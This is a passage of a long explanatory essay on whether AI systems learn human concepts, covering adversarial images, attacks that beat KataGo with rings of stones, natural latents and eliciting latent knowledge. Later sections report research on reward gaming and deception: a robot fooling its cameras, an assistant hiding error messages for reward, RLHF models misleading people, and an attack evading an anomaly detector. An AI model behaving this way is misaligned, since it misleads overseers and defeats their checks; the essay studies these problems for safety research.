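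The attack ruins the picture for people but also adds evidence for the correct label, so the network may not simply be ignoring the change. Borji compared the altered pictures with pictures that had the same amount of random noise. The second network recognised only 14.5% of those with random noise, so the attack had left or added something that other networks could use. People did about equally badly with both. Extra sensitivity could therefore explain part of this result, unlike the results with altered digits.

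On larger photographs, the attack seems to have helped only the targeted model recognise the altered pictures. CLIP recognised 33% of the most altered pictures, compared with 61% of pictures with the same amount of random noise. Adversarial training offered no protection. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way, with a robust accuracy of 45%, still gave the altered pictures the same label every time.

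### Should a classifier be able to say "none of these"?

Most of these networks had no way to reject a picture. An ordinary classifier's probabilities must add up to 100% across the classes on its list, even when the picture is static. Borji's participants could answer "cannot tell", an option the network lacked. On this view, 90% for "cat" means only that "cat" fits better than the other nine labels.

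A network without a "none of these" label could still indicate uncertainty by spreading its probability evenly across the classes. Ordinary training doesn't teach it to do so, because every training picture belongs to one of the classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible pictures, including huge regions far from any photograph. They thought a model might be harder to fool if it also estimated how likely a picture was to occur, because it could lower its confidence when the picture was improbable.

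They also tried adding the missing label by putting their fooling images in a new class, then retrained the network and bred more images against it. This failed on handwritten digits. After 15 rounds, when a quarter of the training pictures were fooling images, the program could still breed new ones that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the network had partly learned to recognise the style of the program that made the pictures. It assigned the new class to 45 of 70 other pictures made with the same type of formula, though people had bred those to look like real objects.

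Later results also suggest that a missing label isn't the whole explanation. CLIP's similarity scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so it could have given static a low score for every description. However, CLIP learned by comparing descriptions with one another, and probably saw little static in training. Feather and colleagues' speech networks had a "null" label as well as 793 words, but people still couldn't recognise the networks' late-stage metamers.

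A network may also contain signs that a picture is unusual without using them in its answer. Borji compared a network's internal activity on altered pictures with its usual activity on CIFAR-10 pictures. This check flagged all of the altered pictures, while checks based on the network's confidence flagged none. When Borji changed the attack to also keep the internal activity looking normal, the first check flagged none either, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

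The objection doesn't apply to the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered. When they changed a 3 into a 5, people agreed that it was a 5, and 5 was one of the labels available to the networks, but the robust networks usually still classified it as a 3.

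## What can be learned from board games and text, where nothing is hidden from people?

When a network mislabels a photograph, it may have responded to something that people can't see. This can't happen in board games such as Go, where each point on the board is either empty or holds a black or white stone, so anyone who has watched the game has all the evidence that a program has. The rules of Go also determine who has won, so the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If a strong program misjudges a position that an amateur judges correctly, the error can't be due to features that people can't perceive.

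### When is a group of stones alive?

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) defines a stone's liberties as the empty points directly beside it, and a chain as adjacent stones of the same colour, which share their liberties. If the opponent fills a chain's last liberty, the chain comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

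A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it as long as its owner responds properly. The safest way to keep a group alive is to enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties.

In Go, a group without two eyes can still survive by capturing the stones around it before it is captured. Suppose a black group has five liberties, the white group around it has four, and neither has an eye. Each player fills one of the other's liberties per turn, so Black wins the race even if White starts. If the white group has six liberties instead, Black loses even if Black starts. A player who miscounts Black's five liberties as ten will see no danger and play elsewhere.

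Calling a group alive is therefore a prediction about whether the opponent can capture it.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by playing against itself. For a given board position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. A search then plays out the promising moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, but only with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin was still not confident of beating it consistently with that head start.

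In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. The researchers blocked that trick and trained another attacker, which found a more interesting weakness.

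The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. Even with 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it.

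People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

### A count that never ends

David Wu, who created KataGo, has a theory about what goes wrong, which he set out in a 2023 discussion of the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of a network like KataGo's mostly passes information between neighbouring points. A simple way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own liberties to the count it receives from one side, then pass the total on to the other. If ℓ(s) is the number of liberties beside stone s, and no two stones share one, the count that s passes to its neighbour t is

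$$m_{s\to t}=\ell(s)+\sum_{u\neq t} m_{u\to s}$$

where the sum covers the other stones connected to s. In a row of three stones in open space, each end stone has three liberties and the middle one has two. The middle stone receives 3 from each side, adds its own 2 and gets 8, which is correct.

The method fails for a ring because the count never reaches an end. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has six liberties in all, and one of its stones has no liberties of its own. After 20 steps, the counts from both directions have each gone all the way round, so that stone's total is 12 liberties. After 40 steps it is 24. A correct method would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn.

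Wu supported the theory by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the error disappeared. Rings around a single eye cause no trouble, because they are small and very common. Large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so self-play did little to train the network to use a better method. Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly the right explanation, but had not traced the calculation inside the network.

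A rule of thumb about eyes can also fail for rings. An eye is usually false, meaning it won't keep the group alive, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a group loops back on itself and lives with two eyes that look false. Wu said in Go Magic's March 2026 interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, that this shape can trick people at first too, but they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

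### How far did retraining help?

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with large rings to start a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against a newer KataGo, it won again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One was to train the attacker and KataGo alternately for nine rounds. The other was to replace the network with a transformer, a design in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly. The table shows how often attackers that used rings beat each program. The result for the December 2023 network with more search comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research organisation FAR.AI.

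| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before retraining | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The figures show that each defence left a weakness that a new attacker could find. They don't show whether KataGo was getting better or worse from year to year, because the attackers differed and had different amounts of training. After the nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers but not the last one. To people, the rings in these attacks differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against.

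The transformer's losses are evidence against the idea that the fault comes from passing information only between neighbours. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, since a program that only plays itself may never explore such positions. The design still seems to matter somewhat. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two designs and cut the estimated success of the attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But they measured this on 24 existing games and did not train a new attacker against their network.

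By the March 2026 interview, KataGo correctly judged the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. Wu still considered the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can differ in size, eyes, liberties and the groups they are fighting, and there are too many combinations to cover with examples.

### A different concept of life, or a miscount?

One commenter in the 2023 discussion argued that KataGo had learned a concept "arbitrarily close to, and yet distinct from" the real concept of liberties. If a concept is defined by everything it includes across all possible cases, a count that goes wrong on every large ring defines a different concept. Ordinary games rarely distinguish the two, just as Yudkowsky's training pictures could not distinguish smiles from molecular smiley faces. Wu also found that several independently trained programs badly misjudged rings. By contrast, the robust image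 models in the earlier experiment disagreed with one another about as often as they disagreed with people. The consistency of the error across Go programs suggests that they learned a different category rather than making random mistakes.

But KataGo's judgement that a ring is safe is also a prediction, and it is wrong. During training, the network learned to predict who would win and which player would own each point at the end of the game, with the correct answers determined by the rules. People who call a group alive are predicting much the same thing. So the faulty count is only a clue to whether the ring will survive, as the dog hairs were the neighbour's clue to who owned the glove.

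KataGo also changes its answer when it gets better evidence. Wang and colleagues found that it typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, then suddenly predicted defeat, often just one move before it lost the ring. With more search, it judged the decisive positions more accurately. This resembles the neighbour withdrawing an answer on seeing the son's name in a glove. The resemblance isn't conclusive, because a program with a strange concept of life would also lower its estimate once it detected that it was about to lose a large part of the board.

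After retraining, KataGo handled some kinds of ring but still failed on others, which is further evidence of a miscount. If it had a single, coherent alternative concept, correcting it on some rings should have helped with the rest, so a collection of unreliable shortcuts would explain this better.

If the network could not detect the ring, the difference would be perceptual, with the program missing something that people can see. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The activity was similar up to one layer, then differed sharply in a few places in the next. The network therefore responds to whether the ring is closed, though the difference might just reflect the faulty count. Retraining changed the activity in the same places.

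Another attack produced a clearer error. Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker that beat the December 2023 KataGo in 91% of games, at 512 visits, by getting it to give away two stones. KataGo played as if it could capture a stone in return, but that capture would have repeated an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid. KataGo failed to take account of this rule, although its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule makes illegal.

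The best explanation for the rings is that the network fails to correctly predict captures, which people and the program both need to predict. The network may use an odd category to make these predictions, but the rules determine whether they are right.

### New ideas without new senses

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, seems to have had useful chess concepts that people lacked. It learned chess by playing itself, without studying human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to extract new chess concepts from AlphaZero and find positions that illustrate them. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and became better at solving them.

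The grandmasters could see every piece on the board, but they lacked a way of grouping positions that would lead them to the right move. The ophthalmologists who learned to tell men's eyes from women's, by contrast, already had the categories and needed to learn which signs to look for. The chess case shows that a new concept does not require a new sense, and that people can sometimes learn it.

The study is limited evidence about concepts, because it involved only four people and a player can find better moves without grasping the idea behind them. The new concepts also did not change the old ones. The same positions still counted as checkmate for AlphaZero and the grandmasters, so the goal of the game stayed the same.

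A program can quickly go from misjudging a position to improving on human analysis, as happened with a famous Go problem from the early 1700s. The problem includes a huge chain with only one liberty left, but capturing it at the wrong moment would be a mistake for the opponent. Normal Go programs badly misjudge the problem because such positions almost never occur. Wu trained a version of KataGo on this position alone for a week, and after about half that time the program began to find good moves that he had not seen in any earlier analysis. Enthusiasts then continued the training for months and used the program to test their own ideas. Wu thinks that, for a time, people and the program together analysed the problem slightly better than either did alone.

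### Do language models have human categories?

Ordinary text has no hidden symbols either, but readers can see every word and still miss patterns, such as the statistical traces that text written by a language model can carry. People have a larger advantage over a model trained only on text, because they have tasted lemons and used hammers, while the model has to rely on what people have written about these things.

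*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared how people and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, represented the meanings of 4,442 words. It covered emotion, salience, how easily people can picture what a word refers to, and the word's links to the senses and movement. Both models matched people closely in areas that didn't depend on the senses or movement, but less well in those that did. GPT-4 matched people more closely than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with having also learned from pictures.

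This is roughly what we'd expect if the models had human categories but less evidence, like the people born blind who sorted animals by appearance. More evidence seems to have brought the model's answers closer to people's. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the pictures contributed.

A later paper, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), concluded that models can learn important aspects of human concepts just by predicting text. The study had language models infer concepts from the context in a prompt, then examined their internal representations. These converged on a common structure that did not depend on the particular context. The structure predicted people's judgements and closely matched patterns of activity in the human brain.

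Such a close match doesn't show that models and people draw the same boundaries between categories. A cook and a botanist might agree about how similar tomatoes are to apples and to carrots, yet disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit. Average agreement can also hide rare failures. A test on ordinary Go positions would almost certainly have missed KataGo's mistakes with rings of stones.

One advantage of studying language models rather than image classifiers is that we can give them a new fact and ask them to reconsider. Suppose a model says that a tomato is a vegetable. If it changes its answer on learning that tomatoes contain seeds, it may have been using the botanist's category without knowing the relevant fact. A model using the cook's category would have no reason to change its answer. As with people, we would also have to try false corrections, since a model may simply be inclined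 to agree.

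## Why would a different concept defeat a specification when a different sense need not?

A new fact can correct a model that shares our category, but not one with a different category. This is the reason to think that a difference in categories threatens concept-based specification more than a difference in perception does.

### The argument in five steps

Suppose that people have labelled some cases correctly and that a system agrees with every label.

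1. The labels settle only the cases that people labelled. Many categories fit all of them and differ elsewhere, as with Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces.
2. A system that shares the intended category but senses more will sort a new case as people would if they had its evidence.
3. A system with a different category can match every label and still sort some new cases differently.
4. More evidence about those cases won't correct it, because it isn't mistaken about the facts.
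5. If the system searches a huge number of options for the one that best fits its category, it may well choose one of those cases.

In an example from *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a page in the online encyclopedia Arbital, people label 3, 5, 13 and 19 as members of a category, and 4, 14 and 28 as non-members. Both "all odd numbers" and "all primes between 3 and 19" fit these labels. If people meant the primes, a system that has learned the odd numbers will wrongly accept 9. Pointing out that 9 is 3 × 3 won't help, because 9 is still odd. A system that had learned the primes might also accept 9 if it misread a smudged 9 as a 7, but a clearer copy would correct that mistake.

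We can put this more generally. Let C(w) be the answer that the human category gives for a case w, and D(w) the answer that the system's category gives. As the system's evidence improves, its answers approach D(w), so the error that remains is

$$P\big(C(w)\neq D(w)\big)$$

This is zero if the categories are the same. If they differ, no sensor can reduce it.

The claim about sharper senses assumes that people have a settled way of applying their category to new cases. If a system learned that the woman and her sister had bought a pair of gloves together, people might not know whether to call the gloves hers. The system would then have no human answer to match, however good its evidence.

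### How a search finds rare mistakes

Suppose a system accepts a million plans for some task, and people who understood the plans would reject only the 1,000 with the highest scores. If the system picks an accepted plan at random, it fails one time in a thousand on average, but if it picks the plan with the highest score, it always fails, even though its category of acceptable plans is the same in both cases.

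A system could also look at n random plans and take the best of them. The chance that it fails is then about 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Plans examined | Chance of choosing a bad one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |
| All 1,000,000 | 100% |

Someone who checked 100 random plans before letting the system loose would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong.

The example assumes that the bad plans score highest. If they scored no better than the others, picking the top plan would fail only once in a thousand times. But there is reason to expect bad plans near the top. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that when an objective depends on only some features of a situation, a system pursuing it will often push the other features to extreme values, even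 if people care about them. For example, a system that has to make screwdrivers might make extremely tiny ones, because they are cheaper and easier to produce.

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack M. Davis applies this worry to neural networks, arguing that a function can judge actions correctly almost every time on natural inputs and still be unsafe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones. Stanislav Fort, who worked with Salvatore on measuring networks' "cat" sets, similarly warned in 2024 that with many dimensions, failures can be so rare that random tests never find one, yet so numerous that a deliberate search finds them easily. A single CIFAR-10 picture has about 10 to the power 3,780 permitted versions. If a network misclassified only one in 10 to the power 1,000 of them, about 10 to the power 2,780 failures would remain.

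Fort sees adversarial examples as a small version of the AI alignment problem, because in both cases people try to convey something they can't write down. But Fort, like Davis, relies mainly on small perturbations, and a network may fail on those because of what it senses. Fort and Davis's argument about search applies whatever causes the failure.

### Search finds sensing errors too

A hard search also favours plans that only look good to the system's sensors. Suppose each plan has a true quality q, and the system's score s is q plus a sensing error e. If q and e are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, the expected quality of a plan with score s is

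$$\mathbb{E}[\,q\mid s\,]=s\cdot\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where σ measures how much each quantity varies. If the errors vary as much as the true quality, half of the top plan's apparent advantage is an illusion. Better sensors that cut the typical error to a tenth would reduce the illusory part to about 1%.

We can add a third quantity, the difference between the system's standard and people's. Better sensors shrink e but don't change this difference. If it varies as much as the quality people care about, half of the top plan's apparent advantage will be worthless to people even with perfect sensors.

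A comment on the Arbital page describes a case from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. People showed a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to do whatever it recognised as success. The robot put the block far from the slot, but where it looked to the cameras as if it was inside. Adding information about the position of the robot's joints fixed the problem. We would expect this if the fault was in the evidence, though the extra training might also have changed what the robot counted as success.

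Better evidence helps only if it covers the weak spot and arrives before the system acts. It also doesn't correct plain errors, such as KataGo's misjudging of rings of stones when it had all the evidence about them. But the rules of Go show that KataGo was wrong, so its developers could train it on the results of games. If a system's category is different from ours, no fact about the world will show that its choice is a mistake, so people have to supply new labels. That can take many rounds, as Nguyen and colleagues found with their fooling images.

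### Why different senses might lead to the same category

If learners could settle on any category that fits the labels, it would be surprising that people understand one another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. They infer that babies have largely identified the possible meanings before they hear the word. Learners would then need labels only to pick a category from a short list.

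John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is an attempt to explain where such a list might come from. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most details of a thing but keeps what helps predict other things. For instance, an astronomer can treat a star as a single heavy point when working out the paths of its planets. According to the hypothesis, some summaries are so useful that many kinds of mind will form them. Minds with different senses could then arrive at the same categories.

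Wentworth and Lorell proved a result of this kind. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable Λ, which the agent infers rather than observes. The result needs three conditions.

- Agreement: Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: for each agent, the latent accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Given the latent, knowing X₁ doesn't help to predict X₂:

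$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Alice's latent, and so is X₂ alone:

$$\Lambda_A=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent always contains enough information to work out hers. The reverse is also true, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her latent can be worked out from each one alone.

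Suppose the woman sews a red thread into every glove she owns, and only those gloves smell of her. Let X₁ be what a person sees, which is the thread and how worn the glove is. Let X₂ be what a dog smells, which is the woman's scent and how damp the glove is. Either sight or smell is then enough to tell whether a glove is hers. Assume also that wear and damp are unrelated, both among her gloves and among everyone else's. Then, once we know whether a glove is hers, we can learn nothing more about its smell from how it looks. "Hers or not" is therefore a natural latent.

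Bob's latent must include this information. Suppose that, given one of its values, the glove is hers with probability p. Bob's latent makes sight and smell independent, so he would expect to find a red thread without her scent with probability p(1 − p). But no such glove exists, and Bob's predictions are the same as Alice's, so p(1 − p) must be 0, which means p is 0 or 1. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short algebraic proof of the general result.

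The result also holds approximately when there are small errors in mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin whose bias could be anything from always tails to always heads. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, then another 1,000. The second batch nearly always reveals which side came up more often in the first, leaving about 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias also nearly determines which side came up more often in the first batch.

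### When the theorem doesn't help

Many sets of observations have no natural latent. Suppose the woman borrows gloves, so that a tenth of other people's gloves also smell of her. The thread still shows who owns a glove, but the scent no longer always does. If half of the gloves are hers, smelling one leaves, on average, about 0.24 bits of uncertainty about whether she owns it. Sight and smell then have no exact natural latent in common.

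Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions. An AI system that predicts much better than people breaks this condition, and even a small disagreement can sometimes undermine the result. The mediation condition is also hard to satisfy, because a network that has only learned to label pictures may have no latent that explains how the parts of a picture are connected.

The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent contains the information Alice uses, but not that Bob sorts by it, which is a larger problem for anyone trying to specify a task. The cleaner knows which gloves belong to the woman but also picks out the son's. People would have to find the right category inside the system and make the system act on it.

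AI systems are also more likely to share some human categories than others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that advanced systems are unlikely to move away from human categories for everyday things such as dogs and chairs, because there may be no better way to pick them out than by the features people use. Systems are more likely to diverge from our theoretical concepts, since scientists keep replacing them, and from concepts people invent for a purpose, such as the pawn in chess, which nobody would think of without the game. Wentworth has put the chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions at 85% or more, but is less sure about human values, which vary between cultures. The hypothesis is therefore a stronger reason to expect that a system can be taught what a strawberry is than that it can be taught which plans are acceptable.

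### Leaving out the unusual cases

A category can differ from the human one and still be safe to search, as long as it contains nothing that people would reject. Suppose the system accepted only 10,000 of the million plans, all of them good. Even the hardest search would then find a good plan, although the system would reject the other 989,000 good plans.

Taylor and colleagues call this kind of category a conservative concept. In their example, people show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest rule that separates them may accept tiny screwdrivers. The narrowest rule accepts only those 10,000 screwdrivers, so the system could never make a new one. They want a rule in between that would lead the system to make a fairly average screwdriver.

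A system can get there by keeping several rules that fit the labels and accepting only what they all accept. In the example with numbers, the rules might be "odd numbers", "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and "primes from 3 to 19". All three accept 7, 11 and 17, but only the first two accept 9, so the system should ask about 9. This works only if the right rule is on the list. If people meant the numbers of their local bus routes and there was no route 7, all three rules would wrongly accept 7.

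Taylor and colleagues found weaknesses in the other methods they considered. People could label strange examples and add them to the training data, but these are hard to judge, and networks trained this way still have other adversarial examples. A system could try to make objects that a second network can't tell from real screwdrivers, but it may lack the exact shade of paint needed to match them. A detector for unusual cases might help, though a search can find cases that evade it, as Borji's attack did.

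In the comments on the Arbital page, one suggestion was that a system learning to make burritos should consider many ideas of what a burrito is and make the thing most likely to be one, instead of the most burrito-like thing possible. The reply was that this might not be enough. If people had labelled stale burritos as bad and fresh ones as good, the system might push freshness to an absurd extreme, unless one of its ideas was that a burrito can be too fresh.

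Taylor and colleagues were unsure what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether people's intuitions about it pick out a single thing. In prohibitions, narrow categories are the dangerous ones, because a system with a narrow idea of harm would leave out unusual harms, and a search could then choose a plan that causes them.

### Can better training remove the mismatch?

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange on this between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky expected that networks would keep "weird squiggles", unusual inputs that a powerful intelligence could find and that would break the intended labelling. He did not think more computing power alone would remove them. Christiano's best guess was that a network needs to be larger to classify every perturbed picture correctly than to classify most of them correctly. He thought adversarial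 training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data.

Davis was cautiously hopeful, mainly because Gaziv and colleagues had found that perturbations made with robust models change what people see. Adversarial training has also improved a good deal since 2017. But robust models still classify clearly visible pictures differently from people, so resisting small perturbations doesn't show that their categories match ours.

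A commenter on Davis's essay raised the more basic difficulty that adversarial training needs a limit on what the attacker can change and a correct label for every altered case. A system that searches through plans has no such limit, and a small change can turn a good plan into a bad one. Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits show that even a simple picture can need a different label after it is altered. Having people judge the altered plans would be slow and expensive, and their judgement may have weak spots too.

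### Does the category have to match everywhere?

Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), accepts that AI systems may be strange inside but denies that this alone makes them unsafe. A cat classifier doesn't have to agree with people about every possible picture, as long as it gets enough of the pictures it actually receives right. Carlsmith argues that an AI system likewise doesn't need to behave well on every conceivable input, as long as it avoids catastrophic behaviour on the inputs it will actually receive that give it a chance to do something like resist shutdown or seize power.

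Carlsmith imagines an AI system that refuses to lie because it cares about honesty, and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that gave the same answers in training. The second system won't necessarily lie when it matters. Two honest people, Bob and Sally, may also disagree about what honesty requires in some bizarre situation. If we trust Sally in an unusual case, the small difference between their concepts isn't enough reason to expect Bob to be dishonest there. Carlsmith admits that the difference makes Bob's behaviour harder to predict.

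This reply disputes that a system will fail in practice just because its category differs from ours somewhere. Carlsmith thinks it matters how the system uses the category. Recognising an unfamiliar cat demands much less of the concept than making the most cat-like image possible. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action available. Suppose our system used its category only to rule plans out, and then took the cheapest of the million that remained. If the 1,000 bad plans were no more likely to be cheap than the rest, it would choose a bad one only once in a thousand times.

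But plans are often easy because they break a rule. If the bad plans are easy because they cut corners in ways the system's category doesn't cover, a search for the easiest plan will find them. AI safety researchers call this problem the nearest unblocked neighbour. Carlsmith notes that it would arise even with human concepts, since human rules have gaps too, but he thinks it is less serious when people restrict what the system is able to do. A strange concept could still make it worse, because people would find it harder to guess where the gaps are.

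Carlsmith also questions whether searches like Salvatore and colleagues' are the right way to find out what a model regards as most cat-like. When people ask an image generator for the most cat-like image, it produces something reasonable. Carlsmith leans towards the search as the better test, because asking may not reveal the answer, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them, but finds the question unclear.

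Despite these arguments, Carlsmith calls relying on AI systems with strange motivations "extremely scary" and says that such systems must meet far higher standards than image classifiers. He hopes that AI systems of intermediate ability will follow instructions about as well as current ones do, and can then help people find a safer way to build more powerful ones. If a few of these systems misbehaved, the others could help deal with them. That would be less reassuring if they were all copies of the same model, because they would share its blind spots.

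In another forum exchange, Christiano agreed that AI systems will probably generalise differently from people, but did not think they need human representations to be safe. The other participant thought a system could safely play Go, prove theorems or do a good deal of engineering without generalising as people do. On sufficiently general and open-ended tasks, though, they thought a system without human representations might cause a catastrophe through an innocent mistake. Both seemed to accept that breaking such a task into narrow ones would reduce the need for human representations.

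They mainly disagreed about how often a system that was trying to do what people want would make a subtle but catastrophic mistake. Christiano thought this would be rare. He mostly worried about mistakes like accidentally starting a nuclear war, and he doubted that making an AI system generalise like a person would do much to prevent that. People with ordinary human concepts could start one by accident too.

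## Can sharper perception defeat a specification by itself?

People can't reliably label what they can't perceive. This is a problem for the argument that only a difference in categories threatens a specification, because that argument starts from the assumption that people have labelled the training cases correctly. If a system senses more than its labellers do, its evidence will contradict some of the labels, and what it learns will depend on which labels are wrong.

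### Labels that record how things look

Suppose inspectors look at 1,000 welds and label each one sound or faulty. Fifty have cracks below the surface that the inspectors can't see, so they label all 50 sound. A system learns from these labels and from ultrasound readings that reveal the cracks. If it learns to tell whether a weld is sound, it will disagree with 50 labels. Training counts every disagreement as an error, so it favours a system that tells whether a weld looks sound to an inspector, which will disagree with none.

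Fifty careless mistakes would not have this effect. Suppose instead that the inspectors could detect every crack but marked 50 welds wrongly at random:

| What went wrong with the labels | Errors if the model tracks soundness | Errors if it tracks appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors missed the 50 hidden cracks | 50 | 0 |
| Inspectors marked 50 random welds wrongly | 50 | about 95 |

Neither model can predict a careless mistake, and the one that relies on appearance also gets most of the hidden cracks wrong. *SIMIT* (2026) similarly distinguishes label errors unrelated to the input, which leave the best answer unchanged even when they are fairly common, from errors concentrated on a model's own mistakes, which reinforce those mistakes.

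*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores the problem through an imaginary vault, where an AI system operates complicated machinery to protect a diamond. The system's predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to take account of the theft to forecast the picture correctly, so its calculations must contain information about the theft.

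The designers could add a second part, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's information into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers whenever people are right, but when people are wrong, only the simulator matches the label, as with the two models of welds.

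Training can still favour the truthful model if it prefers simple models strongly enough. Suppose it minimises the number of errors plus a penalty λ for each unit of complexity K. The model that tracks soundness then wins only if

$$50+\lambda K_{\text{sound}}\;<\;\lambda K_{\text{looks}}$$

That is, the other model has to be so much more complicated that the penalty outweighs 50 errors. With perfect labels, any advantage in simplicity would be enough, but there might not be one. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered the choice between two equally accurate reporters a more fundamental obstacle than bad labels. They thought there were several promising ways to deal with bad labels, such as penalising an answer only when people are confident it is wrong, or training another AI system to point out how the labellers might have been fooled.

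### Rewarding what people can see

The same pressure arises when people judge a system's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of what a system has done, and training makes the preferred behaviour more likely. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when people see only part of the situation. If s is what happened, o(s) what the person saw and G the true value of an outcome, training rewards

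$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim B(\cdot\mid o(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

where B is the person's belief about what probably happened. One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 and a failed one −5, and that a person who sees no error message is 80% sure of success. A failure with a hidden message then earns 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.

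Lang and colleagues proved that, if each situation always looks the same way to the person, a system trained like this either does as well as the best possible system or has at least one of two faults. It leads people to overestimate its results more than the best system would, or it sacrifices real value to make a good impression. The proof relies on people's feedback depending on what they see, and doesn't require the system to have strange concepts.

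Something similar has happened with real language models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that after a model went through ordinary training on human feedback, the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24% on a question-answering task and 18% on a programming task. The errors were subtle but visible, so this is evidence more about what people overlook than about what they can't sense.

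### Do models copy what their labellers miss?

Models don't always learn their labellers' mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a model about as capable as GPT-4 learned a task only from the answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2. The stronger model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) explains that a student model inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest.

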